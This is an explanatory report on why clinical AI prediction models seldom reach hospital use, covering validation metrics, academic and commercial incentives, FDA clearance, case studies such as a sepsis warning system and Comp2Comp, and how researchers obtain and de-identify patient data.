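# From academic medical AI research to clinical practice: data access, validation and deployment

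## What clinical AI is and where the gap between research and hospital use lies

Clinical AI models are computer programs trained on data to produce output meant to inform patient care. *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers publish an estimated 10,000 new prediction models a year. Relatively few enter routine care, and some of these perform worse on the ward than they did in the published tests.

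Most clinical AI models read images, estimate risk or work with text. An image-reading model might mark suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. A risk model uses data from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's computer system for patient records, orders and notes. It might track the vital signs and laboratory results of everyone on a ward and warn the nurses when a patient seems likely to get worse. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can draft a doctor's note from a recorded conversation with the patient. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes all three as already part of everyday care.

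*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzed responses from 2,203 US hospitals to a 2025 survey, weighted to represent the country. It found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI: 73% used it to draft notes from conversations, 70% to predict risks for inpatients and 55% to help interpret images. The survey counted a hospital as a user however little it used the tool, so these figures don't show how many patients the models are used for or how well they work.

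Most hospitals use AI, yet most published models go unused, probably because many hospitals install the same few products. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from their EHR company, and one such company can offer a model to hundreds of hospitals at once.

### Who builds, buys and checks the models

University groups, often working with a teaching hospital, train models and publish papers about them. Start-ups try to sell one or a few models to hospitals. Device makers such as GE Healthcare and Siemens Healthineers sell both scanners and software that analyzes the scans. EHR companies build models into the record systems that hospitals already use. Epic, the US market leader, supplies just over half of the hospitals that Richwine and colleagues studied.

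Hospitals hold the patient data, buy the models and deal with the consequences of using them. Regulators decide which software needs permission before sale. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treats only a subset of health AI as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Payers (private insurers and public programs such as Medicare or Britain's National Health Service) influence whether a hospital can recover what a model costs.

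Several of the best-known systems blur the line between universities and companies, as examples in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, show. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a warning system for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection; a company called Bayesian Health commercialized it, and 13 Cleveland Clinic hospitals have installed it. UC San Diego Health runs its own sepsis model. Stanford's hospital staff use ChatEHR, an in-house language tool that summarizes patient records and had 1,075 trained users within three months of its broad release. Microsoft publishes studies of its diagnostic system much as a university group would. In the hospital survey, 55% of the hospitals with predictive AI reported developing some of it themselves, though Richwine and colleagues suspect that much "self-developed" AI is a commercial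 model with local modifications.

Getting an AI model into clinical use takes statisticians, clinicians, software engineers, regulatory specialists and intellectual property experts. Si and colleagues note that universities lack the infrastructure to bring these people together. Companies may be better placed to handle regulation and sales, but their tools raise more doubts about transparency.

### The steps from idea to routine use

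Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, set out the scientific stages from internal testing to monitoring after installation. With the legal and commercial steps added, the full route looks roughly like this:

1. A team chooses a clinical problem and the decision that the model should inform.
2. The team obtains patient data and permission to use them.
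3. It trains the model and tests it on data held back from the same source.
4. The team, or preferably an independent group, tests the model on patients from elsewhere.
5. A hospital runs the model on live patient data while hiding the output from the staff giving care. This is silent running, also called shadow testing.
6. Researchers compare care with and without the model, ideally in a randomized trial, and look at patient outcomes: results that matter to the patient, such as death, complications or ability to function.
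7. If the software counts as a medical device, its maker obtains the regulator's permission.
8. A hospital agrees to buy the model, and somebody agrees to pay.
9. The hospital connects the model to its computer systems and fits it into the staff's routines.
10. The hospital keeps checking the model, and adjusts or withdraws it when it slips.

Few models go through these steps in order. A company can often sell a product without a randomized trial, and a hospital may run the model silently only after it has signed the contract. A hospital that builds a model for its own use can skip the purchase. It may also have less need for step 4. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a 2026 framework for hospitals, bases the amount of testing on where the model will run and what harm a wrong prediction could do.

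### How researchers measure a model

Suppose a model screens 1,000 inpatients, 50 of whom have a dangerous infection. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, so at 80% sensitivity it flags 40 of the 50. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, so at 90% specificity it does not flag 855 of the other 950 and raises false alarms for 95. Staff therefore see 135 alerts, of which 40 are correct. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is about 30%.

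If only 10 of the 1,000 patients have the infection, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity produces 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value falls to about 7%. Testing a model on a data set with a high proportion of sick patients can therefore make its alerts look far more reliable than they will be on an ordinary ward.

These measures all depend on a threshold, the risk score above which the model flags a patient, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it has to be read alongside calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual event rates. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred patients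 a 20% risk each, about twenty of them should have the event.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows why both matter with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. In a test on 894 women, it had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its risk estimates by 100 would not change the ranking or the AUROC. But no woman would then reach the 10% threshold that doctors often use for advanced surgery, so doctors following the model would advise against it for all of them, including those with cancer.

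Choosing a threshold is a medical judgment. A threshold of 10% means accepting that up to nine women with benign tumors will have advanced surgery for every woman with cancer who has it. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds for ADNEX from 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUROC is high enough by itself to make a model useful, and that even a good AUROC and good calibration together cannot justify using it in practice. Justifying its use also requires weighing the harm of missed cases against the harm of false alarms.

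Where the test patients come from matters as much as the measure. Internal validation tests a model on held-out data from the same source as its training data. It can reveal overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training examples that do not hold for other patients. External validation tests the model on patients from a place or source that played no part in development. Some definitions are broader. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) also includes patients from a different time, so a reported "external validation" may have used patients from the same hospital a few years later.

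A model that works at one outside hospital may not work at the next. Hospitals can check for this through local validation, which means testing a model on their own patients before relying on it. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls for this practice. The federal office for health information technology (ASTP, 2025) found that most US hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated some of their models for accuracy and bias, but fewer had evaluated most or all of them.

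### Three different failures

A clinical AI model may never reach patients, may perform worse in practice than its developers reported, or may work at first and then deteriorate. Discussions of the gap between research and hospital use often treat these as one problem, but they need different solutions. Close monitoring in hospitals does not help models that never left the university, and more research funding will not fix a model that has deteriorated.

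The evidence that most models never reach patients comes from counts at successive stages, from publication to clinical use. Deng and colleagues cite a figure of nearly 250,000 publications describing new clinical prediction models by 2024. In a separate sample of 10,462 algorithms, fewer than 1% had a reported external validation. A 2024 review found 86 randomized trials of clinical AI, most of them at a single center. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) searched the literature from 2010 to the start of 2024 and found 56 models in clinical use.

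Dividing 56 by 250,000 gives a figure that means very little. Saelmans and colleagues looked only for models that forecast a yes-or-no event in a patient's future, which excludes software that diagnoses a disease already present. They could also find only models whose installation somebody had written up, so their count misses a model that a company sells to two hundred hospitals without publishing anything. The numbers do support a weaker claim, that published evidence becomes much scarcer at each step toward use with patients.

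In imaging, at least, more research is reaching the later stages. Stanford HAI counted 536 papers reporting prospective trials of imaging models in 2025, up from 417 the year before. A prospective study follows patients forward instead of looking back at stored data. It doesn't have to randomize anyone, which helps explain why the 2025 count is so much larger than 86. FDA authorization is a poor guide to hospital use. Stanford HAI counted 1,357 authorized AI devices, and MedTech Dive reports that the total has since passed 1,400, but Stanford HAI cautions that clearance does not equal adoption.

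There is more direct evidence that models perform worse outside the setting where they were developed. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a systematic review of deep-learning studies that included external validation. Most of the models performed worse on the external data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, such as an AUROC falling from 0.85 to below 0.75. These studies tested models on external data sets, not in hospital use, so their results suggest that models will perform worse on the ward but don't show it. The best-known example from hospitals is the sepsis model that Epic supplied with its record system.

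Models that deteriorate after installation are harder to count. Patients change, doctors adopt new treatments and laboratories replace their machines, but a model trained on old data keeps applying the old patterns. A validation study is therefore only what *Ethical Pitfalls in AI‐Based Predictive Models in Surgery* calls a "snapshot". Saelmans and colleagues found that developers had updated only 13% of the reviewed models after installation. The rest may have held up well, but it is equally possible that nobody checked them.

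Dataset shift is the general term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can arise between two hospitals in the same year, or within one hospital over several years. Unless someone measures the model's performance at a hospital at the start, the hospital can't later tell whether that performance has declined or the model never suited its patients.

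### Whether "lag" is the right word

Deng and colleagues argue that in many studies, use in care was never part of the research. The work ends with a test on stored data, even where the stated aim is to improve care. They call it "perhaps too generous" to describe the gap as a "translational lag", which implies that better engineering, infrastructure or regulation will close it in time. They explain that a team can test a model on an existing data set within an ordinary research schedule, whereas silent running or a trial requires a hospital's cooperation, further approvals and software that someone must maintain throughout. Live testing may also expose problems that did not appear in the stored data, which gives researchers another reason to stop early.

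Si and colleagues identify a similar problem. They want researchers to start with the decision a model should change, then work backward to the data.

The argument is plausible, but the support for it is mostly indirect. Counting the models that stopped early does not show what their makers intended. Saelmans and colleagues assume the opposite, that researchers build models with the goal of eventually using them. Some models are also unsuited to clinical use. Si and colleagues give the example of psychiatric models that need brain scans, which clinics do not routinely collect. These models may be more useful for selecting trial participants.

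Planning would not fix a badly made model either. Si and colleagues report that reviewers judged almost 90% of the prognostic models from the COVID-19 pandemic to be at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in data or method could have distorted the results. Saelmans and colleagues reached the same verdict on 86% of the publications they reviewed, which describe models already in use, so being in use does not show that a model is well made.

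Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, conclude that the main constraint is now structural rather than technical. They cite scarce prospective external validation, poor fit with clinical work, fragmented infrastructure, unequal performance across patient groups, and uncertainty about cost and oversight. Although their selection process favored records that mentioned prospective evaluation, deployment or economics, only 13 of the 275 records they kept measured workflow, and only 4 contained a formal economic evaluation. The review is good evidence that researchers seldom study how models affect hospital work, but weaker evidence that the models themselves are good enough, because it found external and prospective testing to be uncommon. Asking the developers of a few hundred published models what they had planned to do next would probably reveal more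 about their intent than another count of records.

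## Choosing what to build: what universities and companies are rewarded for

A team decides what a model will predict before training it, and that choice limits who could use it. Deng and colleagues note that many teams pick an outcome because it is convenient and already recorded in billing data or the EHR. For example, a team with ten years of admissions data can train a model to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month. But if doctors have nothing different to offer high-risk patients, the prediction won't change their care, and hospitals have little reason to test the model.

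Even among the 56 models that Saelmans and colleagues found in clinical use, 17 had publications that did not mention an intended user. Careless planning probably explains part of this. But universities and companies also reward particular kinds of work, and universities rarely reward researchers for getting a model into routine care.

### Papers, grants and leaderboards

University researchers need papers to win grants, and both to win promotion. *Implementation science infrastructure in U.S. academic institutions* surveyed centers that study how to get proven methods into routine care. The centers most often said they measure success by grants, publications and funding for training. The study attributes this partly to promotion systems that still put grants and papers first. Since these centers are devoted to changing practice, a machine learning lab probably has even less reason to measure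 its success by how many hospitals use its models.

Developing a new prediction model is a fairly easy way to get a paper, because the team can often use data that others have already collected. The estimate of nearly 250,000 publications on new models comes from Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*. They screened a random sample of 10,660 articles from 1995 to 2020, found 222 that developed a model, scaled that up and extended the trend to 2024. The total is therefore rough, but the duplication is clear within single diseases. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 900 models for breast cancer decisions, over 400 of which predict death.

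In medical imaging, researchers often compete on shared public data sets, known as benchmarks, where a higher score than the last paper's counts as progress. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a selective conference on medical image computing. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat earlier ones, but fewer than 15% backed this up with a statistical test. Among papers on classifying images, the typical gain in accuracy was 0.01 and the typical test set had 500 images, which amounts to five more images classified correctly.

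Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated the probability that each winning method was no better than the runner-up. This probability depends on the size of the gain, the number of test images and how much the two models tend to succeed on the same images. It was above 5% for 86% of the classification papers, and above 30% for 58% of them. For papers on segmentation (outlining an organ or tumor), the shares were lower, at 53% and 25%. The papers rarely reported how much the models' successes overlapped, so the team estimated this from other data sets, and the pattern held across a range of estimates. Showing a real gain of 0.01 in classification would take at least eight times as many images.

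A researcher can therefore publish at a selective conference on a gain too small for the test to confirm. The 86% is not the share of claims that are false, since a method with a 10% chance of being no better is still probably better. In *Beyond Algorithms*, Anastasio (2026) suggests that papers with such small gains get published because reviewers can easily judge a new algorithm with a higher score, whereas a paper on whether the benchmark measures the right thing has no score to show. He thinks writing the second kind of paper is riskiest for junior researchers, who also know that companies hire people for their skill in building models. His article is a perspective, and he presents these as common patterns rather than measured effects.

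Researchers are also rewarded for showing that AI outperforms physicians. Hekler and Buettner (2026) argue in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* that such studies attract prestigious journals and media attention. A study of doctors working with a model is less dramatic, even though it is closer to how a hospital would use the model. Pressure to publish quickly also discourages researchers from testing at several hospitals or recruiting colleagues who understand clinical work and regulation.

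Hekler and Buettner do not measure any of this, for example by comparing where the two kinds of study are published or how often they are cited. There are also counterexamples. The Johns Hopkins group behind the sepsis system that Bayesian Health now sells published its studies of clinicians' adoption and patient outcomes in *Nature Medicine*, a leading journal. But the outcome study covered more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, and few research groups could run a study that large.

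The evidence on grants is even thinner. Arshi and colleagues suggest that funders' emphasis on novelty may discourage the testing of existing models. *Stop comparing spells* contends, based partly on personal experience of peer review, that review panels readily understand a proposal to build a model that predicts some outcome, while a proposal to find out which features of the body predict it sounds vague. *Translatability Analysis of National Institutes of Health–Funded Biomedical Research*, an older study of US government grants for AI research, found that 48% of awards were the standard type for projects that investigators propose themselves, while a main type of small-business grant made up 4.2%. These figures are consistent with funders favouring new models, but a standard grant can also pay for a validation study. It would be much more informative to compare how often proposals to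 build models and proposals to test them are funded.

### Work that earns little credit

Testing someone else's model is the clearest example of useful work that researchers neglect. Arshi and colleagues estimate that about 36,000 articles published from 1995 to 2020 reported an external validation, compared with about 148,000 that developed a model. The share of models that were validated is probably even lower than these figures suggest, because several groups may test the same well-known model. Arshi and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 127 models, which estimated that a model had a 16% chance of being externally validated within five years.

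Some developers don't publish their final model, so other hospitals can't help by testing it. Arshi and colleagues examined in detail 109 articles that used regression, a family of statistical methods whose results usually fit in a short equation. Only 37 of the articles presented the final model.

Maintenance has a similar problem. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that outlines the choroid, a layer of blood vessels at the back of the eye. A collaborator had trained it on healthy eyes, and it made large errors in eyes with macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The team labeled scans of diseased eyes and retrained the model, and its outlines then closely matched those drawn by hand.

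The work raised questions that a new model would not have answered, such as how few new scans are enough and how to stop the model from getting worse on healthy eyes. Ong and colleagues want universities to treat retraining as research in its own right, and say that companies outside health care routinely track and update their models. They write only that researchers "may think" new models win grants and good publications more easily, but such a belief can affect what researchers choose to work on even if it is wrong.

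Studies of clinicians working with AI are slow because the model has to be in use first. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the Johns Hopkins group had to connect its sepsis system to the EHR, find clinicians who would champion it and explain it to the staff. The group switched the system on in one hospital's emergency department in November 2017 and extended it to all inpatient units in March 2018. Between October 2018 and April 2019, it interviewed 20 doctors and nurses, each with at least six months' experience of the system.

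### Investors and paying customers

A start-up usually raises money in rounds. In each round, investors value the company and buy part of it, and the founders need something to show them before the money runs out. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) argues that FDA clearance is much more useful for this than a trial. Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A trial that counts deaths or complications costs more, takes longer and may show no benefit.

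Their article combines a count of trials with an argument about why there are so few. The support for its main claims varies:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Few cleared AI devices have a registered trial | Their own count: 34 of 1,357 |
| The trials rarely measure what matters to patients | Their own count: 3 of the 34 had a patient outcome as the main result, while 28 used accuracy or another indirect measure |
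| Companies sponsor most of the trials | Their own count: 32 of the 34 |
| Investors value clearance far more than evidence of benefit | Citations to an index of start-up maturity, a funding report and an investor's blog post; no valuation figures |
| Payers cover cleared devices whatever the evidence on outcomes | Citations to articles on FDA approval and Medicare payment; no payment data |
| Software changes too fast for long trials | Argument; no data on how often companies update their products |

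The count of 34 is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through registration numbers on the FDA's summary pages, some of which they could not read in full. They linked only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices to a trial, although Stanford HAI counted hundreds of papers on prospective imaging trials in 2025 alone. Many of those papers may concern uncleared software or unregistered studies. The counts also include no comparison with devices that don't use AI, so they can't show that AI companies are unusually reluctant to run trials.

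The claim about investors is plausible because clearance has a date and a public record, and a company can't legally sell a product that counts as a device without it. But nobody in this debate has tested the claim by comparing how much company valuations rise after clearance and after a successful trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues also say they have not ranked the barriers, so their article does not show that investors matter more than, for example, the difficulty of running a trial across several hospitals.

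A company with clearance to sell its product still has to find customers. Hekler and Buettner give the example of Paige Prostate, software that looks for cancer in digital images of prostate tissue. It has FDA authorization and has been tested prospectively at several sites, but it is still used mostly in pilots and studies. They list its dependence on particular scanners, the digital equipment that laboratories need and unclear reimbursement as barriers. The Paige case seems to conflict with the claim that payers cover whatever the FDA clears. By contrast, LumineticsCore, which screens for diabetic eye disease and also has FDA authorization, is in use at more than 1,000 US sites.

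Companies are also drawn to administrative work because they need customers. Reiter writes in the 2026 blog post *AI for Healthcare* that researchers are fixated on supporting medical decisions while clinicians want help with administration. He adds that hospitals have to weigh AI against other investments, such as a new scanner. A doctor who uses a tool to draft notes benefits the same day, whereas a hospital may struggle to prove that a risk model prevented a complication. This probably helps explain why drafting notes was the most common use of AI in the 2025 hospital survey.

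Reiter's remark about what clinicians want is an opinion based on experience. Strong sales do not prove that a tool improves health. He doubts that better note-writing software will change much, and suggests that researchers who want a large effect consider helping patients look after themselves.

### Research that need not reach a hospital, and models that did

Some research does not need to aim at hospital use. A new training method may improve dozens of later models without becoming a product itself. Anastasio criticizes benchmarks but points out that new algorithms can expose bad measures. Models that reconstruct images from scanner data have achieved excellent scores while distorting or suppressing details that matter for diagnosis, which led researchers to examine the scores more closely. He also accepts that benchmark gains can carry over to hospitals when the benchmark closely matches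 the clinical task, such as flagging scans that a radiologist should read first.

This is a good defense of research on methods, but a weaker one of the studies that Deng and colleagues criticize, whose stated aim is better patient care but which stop at a test on stored data.

Companies do pay for trials. They sponsored 32 of the 34 registered trials of cleared devices, while universities sponsored one and shared another with a company. Abulibdeh and colleagues treat company sponsorship as a source of bias, because sponsors have chosen to measure accuracy more often than patient outcomes, but without those sponsors there would be almost no registered trials of these devices. The comparison is a little unfair to universities, since the list starts from products on the market and leaves out university trials of models that nobody sells.

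The Johns Hopkins sepsis system shows that a university model can become a product, and how long that can take. Its developers published an early version in 2015 and had the system running in a hospital by the end of 2017. The university's spin-out, Bayesian Health, received 510(k) clearance for the system in May 2026. By then, several health systems had installed it, and a 2022 study had found that prompt responses to its alerts were associated with fewer deaths.

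Ordinary academic rewards don't fully explain why the group persisted. Healthcare Dive reports that the group's leader, Suchi Saria, began turning the research into a product after her nephew died of sepsis in 2017. A health system with 23 hospitals also invested in the company, according to Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor*. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* accepts that no single cause explains the system's success, but gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it from the start. Few university groups have this combination of personal motivation, investment and clinical involvement.

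Comp2Comp reached the market by a different route. A team led from Stanford built this free, open-source software to find additional information in abdominal CT scans taken for other reasons. One module measures the aorta, the body's main artery, to look for aneurysms (bulges that can burst). Another flags low bone density.

Rao, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Comp2Comp*, tested each module on patients from four outside institutions. On 258 scans, the aorta measurements differed from the radiologists' by an average of 1.6 mm, within the 2 mm limit the team had set in advance. On 371 scans, the bone module had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 78%, above the 70% minimum for each. The team also published weaker results that marketing material might omit. Specificity fell just below 70% on one manufacturer's scanners, and the aorta module's error rose to about 4 mm in patients with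 an implanted graft, whom the clearance does not cover.

Bunkerhill Health, a San Francisco company, took the modules through the FDA rather than Stanford doing so itself. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) lists Bunkerhill as the applicant for the bone module, and the FDA addressed its clearance letter for the aorta module to the company. Bunkerhill put both modules, unchanged, through its quality management system, the documented procedures a device maker follows in developing and supporting its products. *BunkerHill Health*, an unofficial listing of FDA records, shows eight clearances for the company between September 2024 and March 2026. With this kind of arrangement, researchers do not have to found a company around one algorithm, and a company like Bunkerhill can reuse its procedures and regulatory staff for the next one.

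The Comp2Comp platform as a whole has no clearance. A hospital can download the code and test it on its own scans before paying anyone, which is unusual for commercial software. But Bunkerhill holds the clearances, and the supporting tests measured accuracy rather than benefit to patients.

### Questions to settle before building

Collins and colleagues advise researchers to look for existing models first, then test and update the promising ones, and build a new one only if none can work in the intended setting. A team that still wants to build needs to know who will act on the output, what they will do differently, who will pay and how well current practice works. The bone density module is a useful example because it produces a result that nobody asked for.

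Suppose a patient has a CT scan in the emergency department for stomach pain, and the module flags low bone density. The emergency doctor is dealing with the pain, the radiologist may never meet the patient, and the family doctor may not see the result. Probably none of them will act unless the hospital makes one of them responsible. Rao and colleagues mention the same problem with small aneurysms that radiologists find by chance, which do not always lead to a referral.

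The person responsible also needs an action to take. For low bone density, Rao and colleagues propose a DXA scan, the standard X-ray test for osteoporosis, followed if necessary by medication and measures to prevent falls. Some models don't require a clinician to decide whether to act, because their output can directly reorder a radiologist's work queue. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* makes this distinction and warns that when clinicians must decide, the hospital may need to support them with training, feedback and in-person help. Teams may therefore need to plan for this support as well as the software.

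The software uses CT scans that already exist, but each flag may lead to a DXA scan, which somebody also has to pay for. In the test, 43% of patients had low bone density and about a quarter of the flags were wrong. If only 20% of a hospital's patients had it, slightly more than half of the flags would be wrong at the same sensitivity and specificity. The hospital might pay for the software while an insurer or the patient pays for the unnecessary scans, so a team should work out the costs for each of them.

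Finally, the team needs to know what happens without the model. About 20% of eligible Medicare patients get a DXA scan, according to a figure cited by Rao and colleagues, which leaves many people for the module to find. Other tasks offer less room for improvement. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* notes that some models are no better than clinical judgment at catching missed diagnoses or ruling out disease. *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI* calls for studies that compare care guided by a model with existing practice. A team can do much of the groundwork before training a model by reviewing past cases to see how often staff missed the condition, how late they caught it and whether earlier treatment was available.

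## Getting patient data

After choosing a problem, a team needs records of patients whose outcomes are known. A model that looks for pneumonia, for example, learns from thousands of chest X-rays and somebody's judgment of which patients had it. University researchers mostly use public collections or their own hospital's records. Companies more often pay for data or collect it through products that hospitals already use. The source affects what a model can learn and whether outsiders can check it.

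| Source | Who can use it | Cost and waiting time | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (Boston hospital records) | Researchers who take a course and sign an agreement | Free; several business days or more | One hospital; real dates |
| UK Biobank (British volunteers) | Approved university and company researchers | Access fee; application review | People in poor health or on low incomes |
| A hospital's own records | Its staff and their partners | Staff time; approvals and extraction | Care that patients receive elsewhere |
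| Federal networks such as All of Us | Registered researchers | No license fee, but often an agreement with their institution | Varies; often images |
| Epic Cosmos | Researchers at participating health systems | Epic certification for patient-level work | Hospitals that use other record systems |
| Truveta | Subscribers | Subscription | Smaller hospitals |
| Tempus | Business partners and paying customers | Negotiated | Mostly patients without cancer |

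### Public collections

The best-known public collection of hospital records is MIMIC, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a version covering 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022. It includes laboratory results, prescriptions and billing codes, plus bedside measurements for the 65,366 intensive care patients. It excludes people who came in only for planned treatment on an ordinary ward.

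Applicants for access to MIMIC must take a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement. MIT, which produces MIMIC with the hospital, warns that approval may take several business days. It can take longer when demand is high. In 2026, PhysioNet, the online archive that distributes MIMIC, had a waitlist. Under PhysioNet's license, researchers who publish results must share their code.

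Measures that protect patients' privacy also limit what a model can learn. Johnson and colleagues shifted each patient's dates to a random point between 2100 and 2200. The intervals within a patient's record are intact, so a model can still learn that blood pressure fell four hours after a drug. But researchers can't tell which patients were in the unit on the same day, so they can't study how a busy night affected care. They can place an admission only within a three-year period, which keeps them from pinpointing when a new treatment changed the pattern of results. Johnson and colleagues also removed deaths that occurred more than a year after a patient's last discharge.

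Public chest X-ray collections have many images but less reliable labels. ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, and Stanford's CheXpert has 224,316 images of 65,240 patients. In both, software extracted most of the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. A radiologist may not mention a finding that the treating doctor already knows, and software can misread a phrase such as "cannot exclude pneumonia". If the test images have the same kind of labels, a model can score higher by reproducing the software's mistakes.

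UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 British volunteers aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. It offers their genetic data, scans and linked health records for research in the public interest. About one in twenty of the people invited took part, and they are healthier and better off than average. The data are therefore better suited to studying how disease develops over decades than to building a warning system for acutely ill inpatients.

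### Hospital records, networks and company archives

A hospital's own records are a good basis for a model meant for that hospital. The patients are similar to those the model will be used on, the dates are real, and local clinicians can explain odd entries. The main weakness is that the records may not show what happened to patients elsewhere. FDA's *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025) gives the example of people who travel to a specialist center for a procedure but go to the nearest hospital in an emergency. A model trained only on the center's records could treat these patients as having had no complications.

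National networks combine records from many hospitals. In *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI*, Kukhareva and colleagues identified 23 such networks in the US, some public and some commercial. Most give outside researchers only records without direct identifiers, and many have no images or genetic data. Because the US has no universal patient number, one person treated at two hospitals may appear as two people.

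Combining records also takes a lot of work. N3C, a federal network that began with COVID-19 research, has data from more than 80 institutions. The institutions first converted their records into one of four common formats, and all the records were then converted into a single format. Each conversion can lose information when a local code has no exact equivalent.

Epic Cosmos, the largest network run by an EHR company, covers more than 200 million patients. Researchers at participating health systems can run summary searches with Epic's tools, but they need certification from Epic to study individual records and must do so in its secure environment. Truveta, a for-profit company, sells subscriptions to data on 120 million patients, including doctors' notes, and updates the data daily.

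The largest networks are not the ones whose data was used in the most published models. In a review, Kukhareva and colleagues found 34 papers on models built with network data. Only one used Cosmos, and six used All of Us, a federal program that then had about 700,000 volunteers. Easier access may explain much of the difference, but All of Us also offers genetic and wearable-device data, and Epic can build models from Cosmos without publishing papers. Nine papers used data from Optum, a commercial supplier, so groups that can afford to buy data can still do research with it. According to the review's text, four of the 34 models had reached prospective testing or use in care, although its table marks six as deployed.

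Tempus obtains data as a by-product of analyzing tumor samples for cancer doctors. It collects the related medical records and licenses de-identified versions to drug companies. In 2025 AstraZeneca and a start-up called Pathos agreed to pay it $200 million for data and the development of a cancer model. Few university groups could afford anything close to that. Scanner manufacturers also build archives, usually through research agreements with hospitals that own their machines. Outsiders generally can't apply to use these archives and may not be able to find out which hospitals contributed.

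### What a hospital data request involves

A university team that wants the records of 50,000 past admissions usually starts with an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the US. Asking that many former patients for consent is rarely practical, and those who replied would probably differ from those who didn't. The board can waive consent if the risk to patients is minimal and the study could not practicably go ahead otherwise. Researchers who will receive only de-identified records often don't need a full review.

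HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, allows hospitals to de-identify data in two ways. Under the first, Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, most address details and every date more precise than a year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under the second, Expert Determination, a qualified person analyzes the data and documents why the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

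Safe Harbor is cheaper because staff can follow a list, but a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate within six hours can't be trained without times. Expert Determination can preserve more detail, but it requires an expert's work and possibly a new assessment when the data change. For research, HIPAA also permits a limited data set, which keeps dates and some geographic information but requires a data use agreement. Medical images need additional care because an ultrasound image may have the patient's name printed on it, and software can reconstruct a recognizable face from a head scan.

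The data use agreement is a contract that sets out who may see the data, for what purpose and for how long, and it normally forbids attempts to identify patients. It may also settle who owns a model trained on the data. A team that neglects this point could be allowed to publish a model but not to sell it, and have to renegotiate once the hospital knows the model is valuable.

Next, the hospital's data staff extract the records. Even a request for each patient's first result from a lactate test, a blood test used in suspected sepsis, may involve several local codes and units, as well as separate times for when a nurse drew the blood and when the result appeared on the screen. The researchers need someone who knows the local system to tell them which is which.

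Finally, someone has to label the cases. If three radiologists each spend five minutes on each of 10,000 scans, the work takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Teams can avoid much of this work by using existing information. Stanford HAI describes Merlin, a model for CT scans whose developers used radiology reports and diagnosis codes during training. However, a model trained this way also learns from any errors in the reports and codes.

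Figures on the total delay are hard to find. Kukhareva and colleagues list slow ethics review, restrictive agreements and the cost of privacy safeguards among the barriers, but don't report how long each one takes or how much it costs. MIT quotes several days for access to MIMIC, but this covers only the last stage of the process, because the hospital and university have already done the ethics review, de-identification and extraction for all users. A hospital could find its own delays by recording when each request enters and leaves each step.

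### Commercial deals and the disputes they cause

Once a US hospital has properly de-identified records, HIPAA no longer protects them, so the hospital can generally license them to a company without asking patients. In return, it may receive a fee, shares in the company or cheaper access to the resulting product. Companies often want exclusive rights so that competitors can't use an archive they paid to digitize and label. Exclusivity can make the best data set for a disease unavailable to other researchers.

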